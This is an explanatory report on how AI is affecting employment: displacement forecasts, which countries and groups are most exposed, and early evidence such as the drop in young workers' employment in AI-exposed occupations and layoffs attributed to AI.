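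The Congressional Budget Office, which prepares forecasts for the US Congress, doesn't publish a count of jobs lost to AI. Its 2026 outlook projects that AI will add only about 0.1 percentage points a year to the growth of total factor productivity (output per combined unit of labour and capital) over a decade. Under Goldman's conversion factor, a gain that small would displace well under 1% of workers. The figure is small because the early steps of the forecast combine slow adoption with modest savings on a limited set of tasks.

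Between October 2025 and February 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute collected forecasts from 69 economists, 52 AI experts and 38 people with strong forecasting records for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the newest large survey of specialists. The economists gave a 14% chance to "rapid" progress, in which AI by 2030 would outperform people at many tasks and run companies as well as a competent chief executive. In that case, their median forecast was that labour force participation, the share of adults working or looking for work, would fall from 62.6% to 59.1% in 2030 and 55% in 2050. They attributed about half of the fall by 2050 to AI, a net loss of about 10 million jobs. These forecasts are very uncertain, and the 80% range for participation in 2050 is 45.5% to 61%.

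*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* finds that the specialists disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy. Even assuming rapid AI progress, the economists forecast unemployment of only 6%. That is hard to reconcile with their description of the technology, unless they expect slow adoption or plenty of work that people would still pay other people to do. Some did cite the long delays before earlier inventions, such as electricity, raised productivity.

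Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave a much starker warning in May 2025. He said AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within one to five years and push unemployment to 10–20%. The job figure is gross, while the unemployment figure already allows for people finding other work. SIEPR's review quotes him as saying half of all white-collar jobs, which would be a far bigger claim. Amodei published no calculation with the warning, but the scenarios of Korinek and colleagues show roughly what it would take. They set these inputs for the start of 2030, without attaching probabilities to them:

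| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Adoption on those tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where firms use AI | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| *Result:* change in office and professional jobs since mid-2026 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
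| *Result:* unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

If entry-level jobs are a fifth of office jobs, losing half of them would cut office employment by 10%, which is between the substantial and extreme scenarios but somewhat closer to the substantial one. Unemployment would exceed 10% only in something close to the extreme scenario, with fast adoption, almost no new tasks, and former office workers struggling to move into other kinds of work. However, the model leaves out recessions, and a slump of the kind Briggs describes could raise unemployment with much less automation.

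Amodei's colleagues tend to share his view of the technology. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that more than half of Anthropic's staff think AI could handle at least 80% of their current work by 2030, compared with 5% of American workers. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. Anthropic's staff see AI's progress up close, but they also work in software and research, where AI is furthest ahead, and many may be generalising from their own jobs.

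McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics and a co-author of the scenarios, wrote in July that he did not yet see a significant effect from AI on the American labour market. *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (Lichtenberg, 2026) presented this as a rebuttal of Amodei, but it is weaker evidence against him than the headline suggests. In the model that McCrory helped to build, almost all of the difference between the modest and extreme scenarios appears after 2027, so both predict a calm labour market in 2026.

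## Which regions and groups are most at risk

Researchers usually compare countries or groups of workers by applying one set of exposure scores for occupations to different workforces. The results predict where AI could change or replace work, but they do not measure actual job losses. Georgieva (2026), who heads the International Monetary Fund (IMF), wrote in *The World Can’t Afford to Get AI Wrong* that AI had not yet had any apparent impact on the job market.

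### Rich and poor countries

In 2025, the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, published its current index of how exposed jobs are to generative AI, which produces text, images and code. The ILO took nearly 30,000 tasks from Poland's national list of occupations and asked 1,640 workers how far AI could automate a sample of them. Experts reviewed the answers, and the ILO trained a model to rate the remaining tasks. The IMF uses its own scores.

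| Share of jobs exposed | High-income countries | Middle-income countries | Low-income countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| ILO, 2025 index | 34% | 25% (upper), 20% (lower) | 11% |
| IMF | 60% | 40% | 23% |

The IMF's 40% for emerging economies comes from 2024 IMF slides. Georgieva repeated the 60% in October 2026, and allAfrica (2026) reports the 23% from a speech she gave that month. In the latest update of the ILO's figures, *Disruption without Dividend?*, Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler (2026) put exposure at about 32% in high-income countries and 15% in low-income ones. The IMF and the ILO use different scores and cut-offs for exposure, so their percentages aren't comparable, but they rank the groups of countries in the same order.

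Rich countries are more exposed to AI because more of their people work in offices. In *The Jagged Global Economy*, Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) averaged the ILO's AI exposure scores for occupations in 141 countries, weighted by how many people work in each occupation. Luxembourg, with its large financial sector, scored highest at 0.37, and Burundi scored lowest at 0.14. The white-collar share of employment accounts for 91% of the variation between countries. Office and knowledge work makes up 61% of employment in the United States, 14% in India and 5% in Mozambique, where 73% of workers farm.

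According to allAfrica, Georgieva attributed poor countries' lower exposure to slower adoption of AI. Slow adoption may well delay the effects, but it can't explain the 23%, because exposure scores are based on the mix of occupations and don't measure adoption.

Exposure can also help workers, so the ILO tries to separate help from replacement by looking at how much the scores vary among a job's tasks. If some tasks score high and others low, the job still needs a person, and AI would more likely assist. If nearly all score high, AI could replace the worker. Gmyrek and colleagues place about 17% of the world's workers in the first group and 8% in the second.

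Developing countries appear to face less risk from generative AI relative to its potential benefits. The World Bank estimates in its 2026 World Development Report that generative AI puts 14.2% of jobs at risk of automation in high-income countries and 4.5% in developing countries. It also estimates that AI could meaningfully raise productivity in 18.7% of jobs in high-income countries and 16.2% in developing countries (World Bank's *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026)). For every job at risk, AI could improve 1.3 jobs in high-income countries and 3.6 in developing countries.

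Workers need an internet connection to benefit from AI. In the 49 countries with suitable surveys, Gmyrek and colleagues count 442 million jobs that AI could assist, and 67 million of the people in them have no internet access. Nearly every shop assistant in Poland is online, compared with 4.3% in Guinea-Bissau. The workers AI could replace, by contrast, already work at computers. Even in low-income countries, 72% of the college graduates in jobs at risk of automation have internet access. Poor countries could therefore lose jobs to AI before they see much of its benefit.

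The scores probably overstate both the losses and the gains in poor countries, since the index assumes that a job involves the same tasks everywhere. Surveys of workers in 46 countries suggest that people in poorer countries do less analytical work and more manual work than people with the same job title in rich ones. When Gmyrek and colleagues adjusted for this, Ghana, Laos and Sri Lanka fell well down the ranking, and Japan and Singapore rose.

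Rich countries' digital infrastructure is also about three times better than that of low-income countries on the IMF's index, according to Georgieva. An IMF paper for European finance ministers estimated that AI could raise European productivity by about 1% over five years, and that Europe's more advanced economies would gain more because they are better prepared and more exposed (The Express Tribune's *IMF tells EU ministers AI could boost growth but increase economic strains* (2026)).

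### Outsourcing economies

National averages understate the risk to countries that sell office work abroad. India's overall exposure is low because so many Indians farm, but Murugan and colleagues calculate that white-collar workers earn 30% of the country's wages while making up 14% of its workforce. If AI replaced a given share of Indian office workers, the percentage of national wages lost would be about twice the percentage of jobs lost.

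When AI displaces workers in an outsourcing economy, most of the productivity effect that could offset the job losses occurs abroad. Suppose a bank in Ohio pays a call centre $10 million a year and replaces it with an AI service that costs $2 million. If the call centre is also in Ohio, the $8 million saving goes to the bank's owners and customers, mostly in the same country as the dismissed agents. They may spend it on things those agents could produce, and the government can tax it to support them. If the call centre is in Manila, the Philippines loses $10 million of export income, the saving stays in the United States, and the AI company's $2 million probably goes there too. The Philippine government can tax neither. The World Bank notes that a small number of countries and companies build the most advanced systems, so most outsourcing economies would be in this position unless richer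 countries agreed to share the profits.

The Philippines has the most at stake. Its exports of digitally delivered services grew from $4.2 billion in 2005 to $29.4 billion in 2023, according to Manila Bulletin's *AI threatens call center jobs despite Philippines' global success* (2025). *Artificial Intelligence and the Philippine Labor Market*, an IMF working paper by Cucio and Hennig (2025), estimates that about a third of Philippine workers are highly exposed to AI, and that AI would mainly assist about 60% of those. The rest, 14% of the whole workforce according to BusinessWorld, hold jobs that AI could more easily take over. Outsourcing has the highest proportion of such jobs of any sector.

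The Philippine contact-centre and business-process industry hasn't shrunk so far. By its own count, it employed 1.68 million people in 2025 and hired more than 60,000 agents that year. The Manila Times (2026) points out that the industry could keep growing while its entry-level work disappears.

Gmyrek and colleagues cite a study by Betai and Chen of a large online freelance marketplace where most buyers are in rich countries and most sellers are in developing ones. After ChatGPT's launch, outsourced service positions fell by an average of 39% and the total value of contracts fell by 48%. Call centres may well see smaller or later losses, because they work under longer contracts and handle customers' private data, whereas clients can drop a freelancer after a single job.

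Kenya's outsourcing industry is much smaller, and the bigger risk there is that the jobs are never created, which would not show up in statistics on job losses. Clerical work gave many women and young people in today's rich countries their first good job. Gmyrek and colleagues warn of a "white-collar bypass", in which AI does that work before poorer countries have built up an office workforce.

Some countries depend on rich economies for the money their migrants send home. These remittances amount to about a quarter of GDP in Honduras, Guatemala and El Salvador, and more than 80% of them come from the United States. Remittances from Russia equal 37% of Tajikistan's GDP. Murugan and colleagues find that all four countries are much more exposed to AI when these payments are included. This may overstate the danger, because the payments depend on the migrants' own jobs, and a migrant on a building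 site is much less exposed than the average American or Russian worker.

### Cities and clerical work

Exposure to AI is higher in cities, where office work is concentrated. Gmyrek and colleagues use survey data on 1.4 million workers to compare people of the same sex, age group, education and sector. Their estimates imply that city workers' odds of holding a job at risk of automation, rather than an unexposed one, are about 27% higher than rural workers'. For jobs that AI would more likely assist, the difference is only 4%. The overall gap is larger, because comparing workers within the same sector leaves out the effect of farming being mostly rural. In Latin America, according to the World Bank's *Generative AI and Jobs in Latin America and the Caribbean*, the gains from AI are also more likely in urban, educated and formal work. Rural workers may therefore lose fewer jobs to AI but also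 benefit less from it.

Women are more exposed than men in most countries, mainly because of clerical work. Secretaries, receptionists and payroll clerks spend their days on drafting, scheduling, filing and data entry, which language models do well, and women hold most of these jobs. Men more often work in construction, manufacturing and the manual trades. The People Space's *What ILO’s Global Index tells us about GenAI and jobs* reports that 4.7% of employed women worldwide are in the most exposed category of jobs in the ILO's 2025 index, compared with 2.4% of men. In high-income countries the figures are 9.6% and 3.5%.

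When Gmyrek and colleagues add the next most exposed category, they find 17% of women and 11% of men at risk of automation in high-income countries. Subtracting the earlier figures leaves about 7.5% of each sex in this second category, which includes many jobs in computing and business administration. The subtraction is rough because the two sets of figures cover different samples of countries, but it suggests that clerical work accounts for nearly all of the difference between women and men.

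A 2026 ILO brief, *Gen AI, occupational segregation and gender equality in the world of work*, places 16% of female-dominated occupations in the highest-risk categories, compared with 3% of male-dominated ones. Women also held only about 30% of jobs in AI in 2022, so they are less likely to get the new work.

Women's jobs are more exposed to AI than men's in 126 of the 138 countries where Murugan and colleagues could compare the two. In the Philippines, about half of women's jobs and a quarter of men's are highly exposed, according to an IMF estimate reported by Cebu Daily News. Men are more exposed in India and Pakistan, because working women there are more likely to work on farms and in household businesses. In India, this is mainly because women have had less access to office jobs.

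### Age, education, pay and race

Younger workers are more likely to hold jobs that AI could replace. In upper-middle-income countries, 10.4% of workers aged 16 to 35 are in jobs at risk of automation, compared with 4.3% of those aged 56 to 65. Older workers are more likely to hold jobs that AI would assist, perhaps because people move from routine tasks to judgement and supervision as they gain experience. This pattern fits early evidence, summarised in Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market*, that employment has fallen more for young Americans in highly exposed occupations.

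Exposure also rises with education, unlike in earlier waves of automation. According to *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of the research, robots mainly affected manual jobs and software mainly affected routine office jobs, while AI has begun to reach non-routine work that economists once thought safe. About 33% of college graduates are exposed in low-income countries and 38% in high-income ones, a much smaller gap than the one between their entire workforces.

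Better-paid workers are also more exposed, especially in poor countries. In Senegal, 30% of workers in the richest fifth of households are in exposed jobs, compared with 6% in the poorest fifth. The difference is much smaller in Chile, where rich and poor households have more similar jobs. Gmyrek and colleagues expect AI to narrow some income gaps by displacing above-median earners, and to widen others by making people in well-paid jobs more productive. In both cases, few of the direct gains would go to the poorest households.

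These estimates mostly leave out race. Gmyrek and colleagues break exposure down by sex, age, education and household income, and the main American study of workers' ability to adapt scores occupations, not individuals. This omission could matter because Black and Hispanic households in the United States have much less wealth on average than white ones, so two people in the same exposed job could differ greatly in their ability to cope with losing it.

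### Who could adapt

Workers can recover from losing a job far more easily if they have savings, widely useful skills and many employers nearby. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (Manning and Aguirre, 2026) combines four such factors into an index of *adaptive capacity* for 356 occupations, which cover 96% of the American workforce.

Manning and Aguirre rank occupations from 0 to 100 by averaging four factors with equal weight. These are the workers' median liquid savings, excluding homes, businesses and vehicles; how closely their skills match those of other occupations, with growing occupations counting for more; the density of jobs where they live; and the share aged 55 or over, which lowers the score. Evidence from past job losses supports each factor. For example, Americans aged 55 to 64 who lost a job were 16 percentage points less likely to find another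 than those aged 35 to 44.

US workers who are more exposed to AI also tend to have more capacity to adapt to losing their jobs, with a correlation of 0.5. Of the 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter of the workforce, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-median adaptive capacity. But 6.1 million, or 4.2% of the workforce, are in the bottom quarter for adaptive capacity. About 86% of them, or roughly 5.2 million, are women, according to *Measuring US workers’ capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* (Manning, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026).

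| Occupation | Exposure | Adaptive capacity (0–100) | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretaries and administrative assistants (general) | 59% | 14 | 1.7 million |
| General office clerks | 50% | 22 | 2.5 million |
| Medical secretaries | 62% | 23 | 831,000 |
| Interpreters and translators | 82% | 29 | 53,000 |
| Receptionists and information clerks | 58% | 30 | 965,000 |
| Financial and investment analysts | 50% | 99 | 341,000 |
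| Web and digital interface designers | 68% | 100 | 111,000 |

The first three occupations account for 5 million of the 6.1 million people. Raising the cut-off from the 25th to about the 30th percentile would add 1.3 million people to the total, most of them receptionists.

These workers are spread across the country, making up between 3.1% and 5.2% of employment in nine out of ten American metropolitan and small-town areas. The highest shares are in college towns such as Laramie, Wyoming, and state capitals such as Frankfort, Kentucky, where universities and government offices employ many clerks. A clerk who loses a university job in Laramie has few other large employers to try. San Jose and Seattle, where much of the AI industry is based, have some of the lowest shares.

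The evidence is mixed on how easily professionals would recover from losing their jobs. One of the studies that Manning and Aguirre review found that displaced workers with a bachelor's degree lost 20% of their wages, compared with 3% for those who hadn't finished high school, because the graduates' skills were tied more closely to their old employer. Another found the reverse. Some professionals, such as analysts with no savings, are also more vulnerable than the average for their occupation suggests.

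The index is a guide to ordinary job losses, in which displaced workers look for work in an economy that still has plenty of jobs. Its measure of transferable skills doesn't account for whether the other jobs are also exposed to AI. A financial analyst scores well because many analytical jobs need similar skills, but AI could reduce hiring in all of them at once. Manning and Aguirre acknowledge that their historical evidence might not hold if AI made whole sets of skills redundant, or if many clerical workers moved into an occupation such as child care at the same time. If wages fell across most occupations, savings would be the most dependable of the four factors, because they help even workers who can't find another job.

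### If robots could do manual work

Nearly all of these patterns depend on AI being much better at office work than at physical work. Capable, cheap robots would expose builders, drivers, cleaners and farm workers, so men, rural areas and people with less education would move up the ranking. None of the estimates above quantifies this effect. Rich countries would probably be affected first because their wages are higher, even though poor countries have more manual workers. A robot that is cheap enough to replace a building worker in Ohio may still be too expensive to replace a farmhand in Mozambique.

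Many of the workers newly at risk would also be less able to cope. In Manning and Aguirre's data, savings and AI exposure have a correlation of 0.59, so workers with little exposure today tend to have the least savings. Some skilled tradespeople, such as electricians, are exceptions with high adaptive capacity. Clerical workers who had moved into warehouse or care work after losing an office job could be displaced again.

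## What employment data show so far

The American labour market was weak in late 2026, but the national figures show no large loss of work to AI. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reports that payrolls shrank by 6,000 in November, when analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000, and that unemployment was 4.0%. One month's figure is weak evidence because the payroll survey has a margin of error of more than 100,000 jobs. *U.S. economy surprisingly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (Brown, 2026) shows that the monthly change in 2026 ranged from a loss of 156,000 in February to a gain of 214,000 in March.

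The biggest losses in November came in industries where AI does little of the work. Leisure and hospitality lost 31,000 jobs, and transport and warehousing lost 13,000. Heather Long, chief economist at Navy Federal Credit Union, called the job market "low hire, low fire", meaning that employers hire few people and dismiss few. This is harder on people looking for a first job than on those who already have one.

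The unemployment rate can stay low even when workers are displaced, because it counts only people who are looking for work. The American labour force shrank by a million people over the year. If all of them had kept looking and found nothing, unemployment would have been about 4.6%. The effect is probably smaller, since some of them will have retired.

Unemployment has not risen faster in the occupations most exposed to AI, though it should have if AI were putting many people out of work. Between 2022 and 2026 the rate rose by 0.77 percentage points among the most exposed fifth of workers and by 0.85 points among the least exposed fifth, according to SIEPR. Massenkoff and McCrory, the Anthropic economists who devised the measure of observed exposure, ran a similar test on the government's monthly household survey. They compared the most exposed quarter of workers with the 30% whose jobs showed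 no AI use, and found no significant change in the unemployment gap between the two groups since ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Their method would have detected a rise of about one percentage point, but could have missed a smaller one.

*Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (Gimbel et al., 2025), from the Budget Lab at Yale, examines a different sign of disruption, a change in the mix of jobs. It calculates what share of workers would have to switch occupations to restore the mix of late 2022. The mix had changed only about one percentage point more than it did over a similar period when the internet was spreading, and the change had begun to speed up before ChatGPT was released.

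All three tests miss graduates who have never had a job, because the household survey classifies unemployed people by their last job and so assigns them no occupation. Almost all the evidence that AI has reduced employment is about these graduates.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

The most detailed evidence comes from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for American employers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses ADP's records to follow a fixed set of firms, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees, from January 2021 to June 2026. The three Stanford economists rank occupations by exposure to AI, mainly on Eloundou and colleagues' scale, and divide them into five groups, or quintiles. They first published the study in August 2025 and revised it a year later.

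For all ages combined, the data show no widespread displacement. Employment in the sample grew by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% in the fifth most exposed to AI.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, by contrast, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young people in exposed jobs in 2022, there were 89 in 2026, and there would have been 110 if those jobs had grown as fast as the less exposed ones. The study is known for this 19% shortfall, which is how far 89 falls below 110. The same calculation gave 15% in July 2025, so the gap is still widening. Experienced workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap.

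The 19% measures how far one group has fallen behind another, not how many jobs were lost. If 100 young people work in exposed jobs and 100 in other jobs, and ten who would have become junior programmers train as nurses instead, exposed jobs employ 90 and the others 110. That is a shortfall of 18%, though everybody has work. Some of this shift into less exposed jobs has happened. The two most exposed fifths of jobs employed about 57% of young workers in 2022, and their decline reduced employment in that age group by about six percentage points. Growth in less exposed jobs made up about four of those points, and young people's total employment fell by 1.9%. Employment in every older age group grew meanwhile, by as much as 11% among people aged 35 to 40, so young workers did lose ground, though by much less than 19%.

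The loss is also too small to noticeably change the national totals. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample.

Young people's employment in AI-exposed occupations fell because employers hired fewer of them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that the rate at which young workers left or lost their jobs fell after 2022, by at least as much in highly exposed occupations as in the least exposed. If firms had been replacing existing staff with AI, that rate should have risen in the exposed occupations. Instead, hiring rates diverged between the two groups. In *Young Workers’ Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure*, the Dallas Fed economists Atkinson and Yamco (2026) find that employment falls as exposure rises, but only for younger workers, and mainly because fewer people move straight into a job from outside the workforce, as students do when they graduate.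 They estimate that this has raised overall unemployment only slightly. Massenkoff and McCrory also found a drop of about 14% in the rate at which people aged 22 to 25 started jobs in exposed occupations, although it was barely statistically significant.

How people use AI also seems to matter. Anthropic classifies conversations with Claude by whether the model does a task for the user (automation) or helps the user do it (complementary use). Brynjolfsson and colleagues include both measures in one regression. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment was about 10% lower for each standard deviation of additional automation, while complementary use had no significant association with employment. The link with automation weakens with each older age group and nearly disappears after 40. Among workers aged 41 to 49, more complementary use was associated with about 2% higher employment.

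The study's best evidence that AI is responsible is that young workers were hurt only in jobs where people hand tasks over to a chatbot, a pattern that high interest rates or remote work wouldn't obviously produce. But tasks that are easy to hand over also tend to be routine, and routine office work was shrinking before anyone used language models. The economists' explanation is that AI is good at knowledge that people can write down and teach, which is most of what a new graduate has to offer. Experienced workers also know things they picked up on the job, and AI is worse at those.

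Brynjolfsson and colleagues find little difference in base pay between more and less exposed jobs, either for young workers on average or for new hires, although displacement lowers wages in the simple task model. Employers rarely cut salaries, so wages may be slow to respond. The data also leave out bonuses and shares, which make up a large part of pay in some of the most exposed jobs.

### How much of the gap AI explains

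The Stanford economists describe the gap but don't claim that AI caused it. The main rival explanations are interest rates, a correction after the pandemic, remote work and changes in education. The economists test each one by comparing occupations that are similar in that respect but differ in exposure to AI. The table shows the percentage-point change from November 2022 to June 2026 in employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations, relative to the least exposed fifth.

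| Occupations made comparable by | Firms followed since 2018 | Firms followed since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 | −19.3 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −17.4 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | −18.5 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 | −5.9 |
| All three | −8.0 | −5.1 |

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. Higher rates make firms more careful about hiring, and two of the papers that SIEPR reviews find that hiring in exposed occupations began to fall after the Fed's move but before ChatGPT's release. Adjusting for interest rates barely changes the Stanford estimate. However, the adjustment uses a measure of sensitivity to interest rates that is based on rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, such as construction, so it may miss how the 2022 increases affected software firms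 and consultancies. The study has stronger support from the fact that the gap kept growing after rates had peaked and begun to fall.

Many companies, especially in technology, hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back, but this doesn't seem to fully explain the gap in young people's employment between the occupations most and least exposed to AI. The gap is almost the same without computer occupations and only slightly smaller without technology firms. Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed between 2018–19 and mid-2020, then fell back to its starting level by November 2022. It has since fallen by about another 17 points, whereas a simple correction would have stopped at the starting level. Still, the decline was already under way when ChatGPT was released, and the models of 2022 and early 2023 could do very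 little of a junior employee's job. SIEPR notes that after the Stanford team added controls, the decline was not notable until 2024, which fits AI's development much better.

**Education.** Adjusting for education matters most, since it cuts the estimate by half or more, but it is also the hardest adjustment to interpret. The pandemic may have damaged schooling and universities, making employers less keen on new graduates for reasons unrelated to AI. The lower estimates would then be closer to the truth. Or AI may replace the kind of knowledge that degrees provide, in which case adjusting for education removes part of the effect that the study is trying to measure. Researchers can't tell from the data which explanation is right, partly because no occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35% graduates, which leaves few similar occupations to compare. Education can't explain everything,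 though, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues also find a gap among occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees, and there it extends to workers up to the age of 30.

ADP's clients also may not resemble the rest of the economy, since they are larger than average and the sample overrepresents exposed occupations. Between 2022 and 2024, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 13.2 points relative to the least exposed fifth in the ADP data, but by only 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, the Census Bureau's large annual household survey. The survey estimate's range of uncertainty runs from a fall of 5.5 points to a rise of 1.1, so it is consistent with no effect.

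The two sources agree closely within professional services, information and finance, where the gap is 23.1 points in the ADP data and 21.3 in the survey. They disagree in education, health and public administration, where the survey shows young people's employment growing much faster in exposed occupations. The Census Bureau changed how it weights the survey in 2024, which accounts for some of the difference. It seems that young people have lost ground in white-collar industries, while schools, hospitals and government offices that aren't ADP clients have taken on many of them. The 19% figure is not a reliable estimate for the whole country.

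Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen also compare exposed and unexposed jobs inside the same firm, so that a company's general troubles affect both equally. The results still point to a decline, but the economists acknowledge in *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), their summary of the revision, that these estimates now depend more on the choice of method.

On this evidence, AI has probably reduced the hiring of young white-collar workers since about 2024, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. If the education adjustment is right, the effect could be 5 to 9 points in the firms in ADP's data, but chance could explain estimates that small.

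### Workers and firms that use AI

Comparing occupations can show only that exposed jobs did worse. It is more useful to know who uses AI and what happened to them afterwards, which Danish records make possible. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 highly exposed occupations, including marketing, IT support and teaching, and linked their answers to monthly government records through December 2024. They then compared changes in pay and hours between workers who used chatbots and workers who didn't, a method called difference-in-differences. If both groups' hours rose by 1%, the estimated effect would be zero.

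*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* rules out effects larger than 2% on earnings or recorded hours two years after ChatGPT's release, both for individual workers and for whole workplaces. Most employers in the occupations studied had introduced chatbots, and workers said the tools made them more productive, but employers reorganised tasks rather than making large changes to pay or hours. The result also holds for heavy users, early adopters and early-career jobs, according to *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, a version of the same paper with a different title.

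The Danish data end in 2024, and AI has improved enormously since then. But this doesn't fully explain why the Danish and American studies differ, because the ADP gap was already about 13 points in 2024. Perhaps employers cut back on juniors whether or not they had adopted AI, for example because they expected to need fewer soon. Comparing employers that use AI with those that don't would miss this, since junior employment would fall in both groups. Or perhaps most of the early American gap had little to do with AI. The Danish result for early-career jobs is the strongest single piece of evidence for this second explanation.

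Firm-level studies from elsewhere in Europe disagree with each other. Aldasoro and colleagues (2026), in *AI adoption, productivity and employment*, published by the Bank for International Settlements, used data on more than 12,000 firms in the European Union and the United States. Because successful firms may adopt AI more readily, they predicted each European firm's adoption from that of similar American firms. They estimate that adopting AI raised output per worker by about 4% and didn't reduce employment.

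*Generative AI and Labor Market Outcomes* (Klein Teeselink, 2025) compares British firms whose staff were more and less exposed to language models. The more exposed firms cut employment by about 4.5%, and junior positions by about 5.8%. Like the Stanford study, it relies on exposure instead of actual use, and it has the same weakness, which is that firms full of office workers differ from other firms in many ways besides AI.

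Studies of actual adopters have the opposite weakness, because firms choose whether to adopt. SIEPR cites a study by the payments company Ramp in which employment grew by 10% in the two years after firms bought business AI tools, and grew most at the firms that spent the most per employee. If those firms were already growing by 5% a year, they would have grown by about 10% without AI. Firms in trouble are less likely to buy new tools, so simple comparisons between adopters and other firms make AI look better for jobs than it is.

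Adopters may also grow at other firms' expense. If an insurer uses AI to settle claims faster and wins customers from its rivals, it might hire more people while the rivals lay off even more. A study of adopters would count the hiring and could treat the layoffs as evidence that firms without AI do worse. Economy-wide data would include both, but they can't separate the effects of AI from those of everything else that happened after 2022.

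Brynjolfsson and colleagues sort American states by Claude use relative to the size of the workforce. Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations fell by about 19% in the states with the most use, and fell least in the states with the least use. This pattern would be expected if AI were the cause, but the states with the most use also tend to have large technology industries, where companies had other reasons to stop hiring.

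Most managers report that AI has not changed employment at their firms. According to SIEPR, about 5% of firms in the Census Bureau's business survey say AI has affected their employment, and as many report gains as losses. In a survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, 80% of executives said AI investments had not yet changed their headcount or productivity.

### Layoffs that employers attribute to AI

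News reports often rely on a count by Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs. The firm counts the job cuts that employers announce and records the reasons they give. Employers cited AI for 20,992 cuts in November 2026, or 28% of the month's total, according to Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026). That brought the number of cuts attributed to AI to 142,393 for the year and 214,218 since 2023.

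About 29 million American jobs disappear in an ordinary year, and the cuts attributed to AI in 2026 equal roughly one in every 200 of those losses. Employers announced 692,510 job cuts for all reasons in the first eleven months of 2026, 41% fewer than in the same months of 2025, according to Blumenfeld (2026) in *Challenger Report*.

The number of job cuts that employers attribute to AI varies widely from month to month. Employers had cited AI for 112,713 cuts by the end of July, an average of about 16,000 a month, according to Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026). The average fell to about 2,900 from August to October, then the count rose to 21,000 in November. These swings mostly reflect when a few large companies announce their plans, rather than changes in what AI can do. Some of those plans stretch over years. In November, the consumer goods company Procter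 & Gamble said it would cut its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030, and named AI among its reasons.

The count can overstate displacement because AI is a convenient reason for companies to give for job cuts. A chief executive who says that AI has made staff unnecessary sounds more impressive to investors than one who admits to hiring too many people in 2021. SIEPR cites both Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and the technology investor Marc Andreessen as saying that companies use AI as an excuse. Both have a commercial interest in AI not being blamed, but many labour economists are also sceptical. Some companies also cut staff to free up money for AI investment. Those workers lose their jobs because of AI, but this isn't displacement in the usual sense, since AI hasn't taken over their tasks. The count also includes some announced cuts that never happen.

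The count can also understate displacement, perhaps by a lot. It includes only cuts that employers announce, so it misses a firm that reduces its yearly graduate hiring from 100 to 80. Human resources executives say that AI shows up more in merged roles and unfilled posts than in layoffs, according to SIEPR. The decline among young workers in the ADP data also happened this way, so almost none of it would appear in Challenger's figures. The loss of outsourced work abroad would not appear either.

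The two errors don't cancel out predictably. The announcements are useful mainly for showing which industries are planning around AI. In November insurers announced 5,711 cuts for all reasons, the most on record for that industry, and Allstate was among the employers that cited AI. Technology companies had accounted for most of the earlier announcements.

### Jobs from building AI

AI also creates jobs, most visibly so far in building and equipping data centres, the warehouses full of computers that AI runs on. Rainey credits AI investment with helping American manufacturing add 13,000 jobs in November, when construction added 8,000. The total is, by coincidence, almost the same as the number of job cuts that employers blamed on AI that month. The two can't be compared directly, because the gains are net changes in two whole industries from all causes, and the cuts are plans that may take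 years to carry out.

Jobs building data centres do little for the people most likely to lose work to AI. The sites need electricians, pipefitters and steelworkers, and a 24-year-old who can't find a first job in marketing would need years of training to enter one of those trades. The work is also temporary. A large site might employ a thousand or more builders for a year or two, then run with a permanent staff of a hundred or so. Construction employment therefore depends on how many new data centres companies start each year. If companies stopped expanding, most of the building jobs would go, but the finished centres would still run any AI that had replaced workers.

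### The precedent of industrial robots

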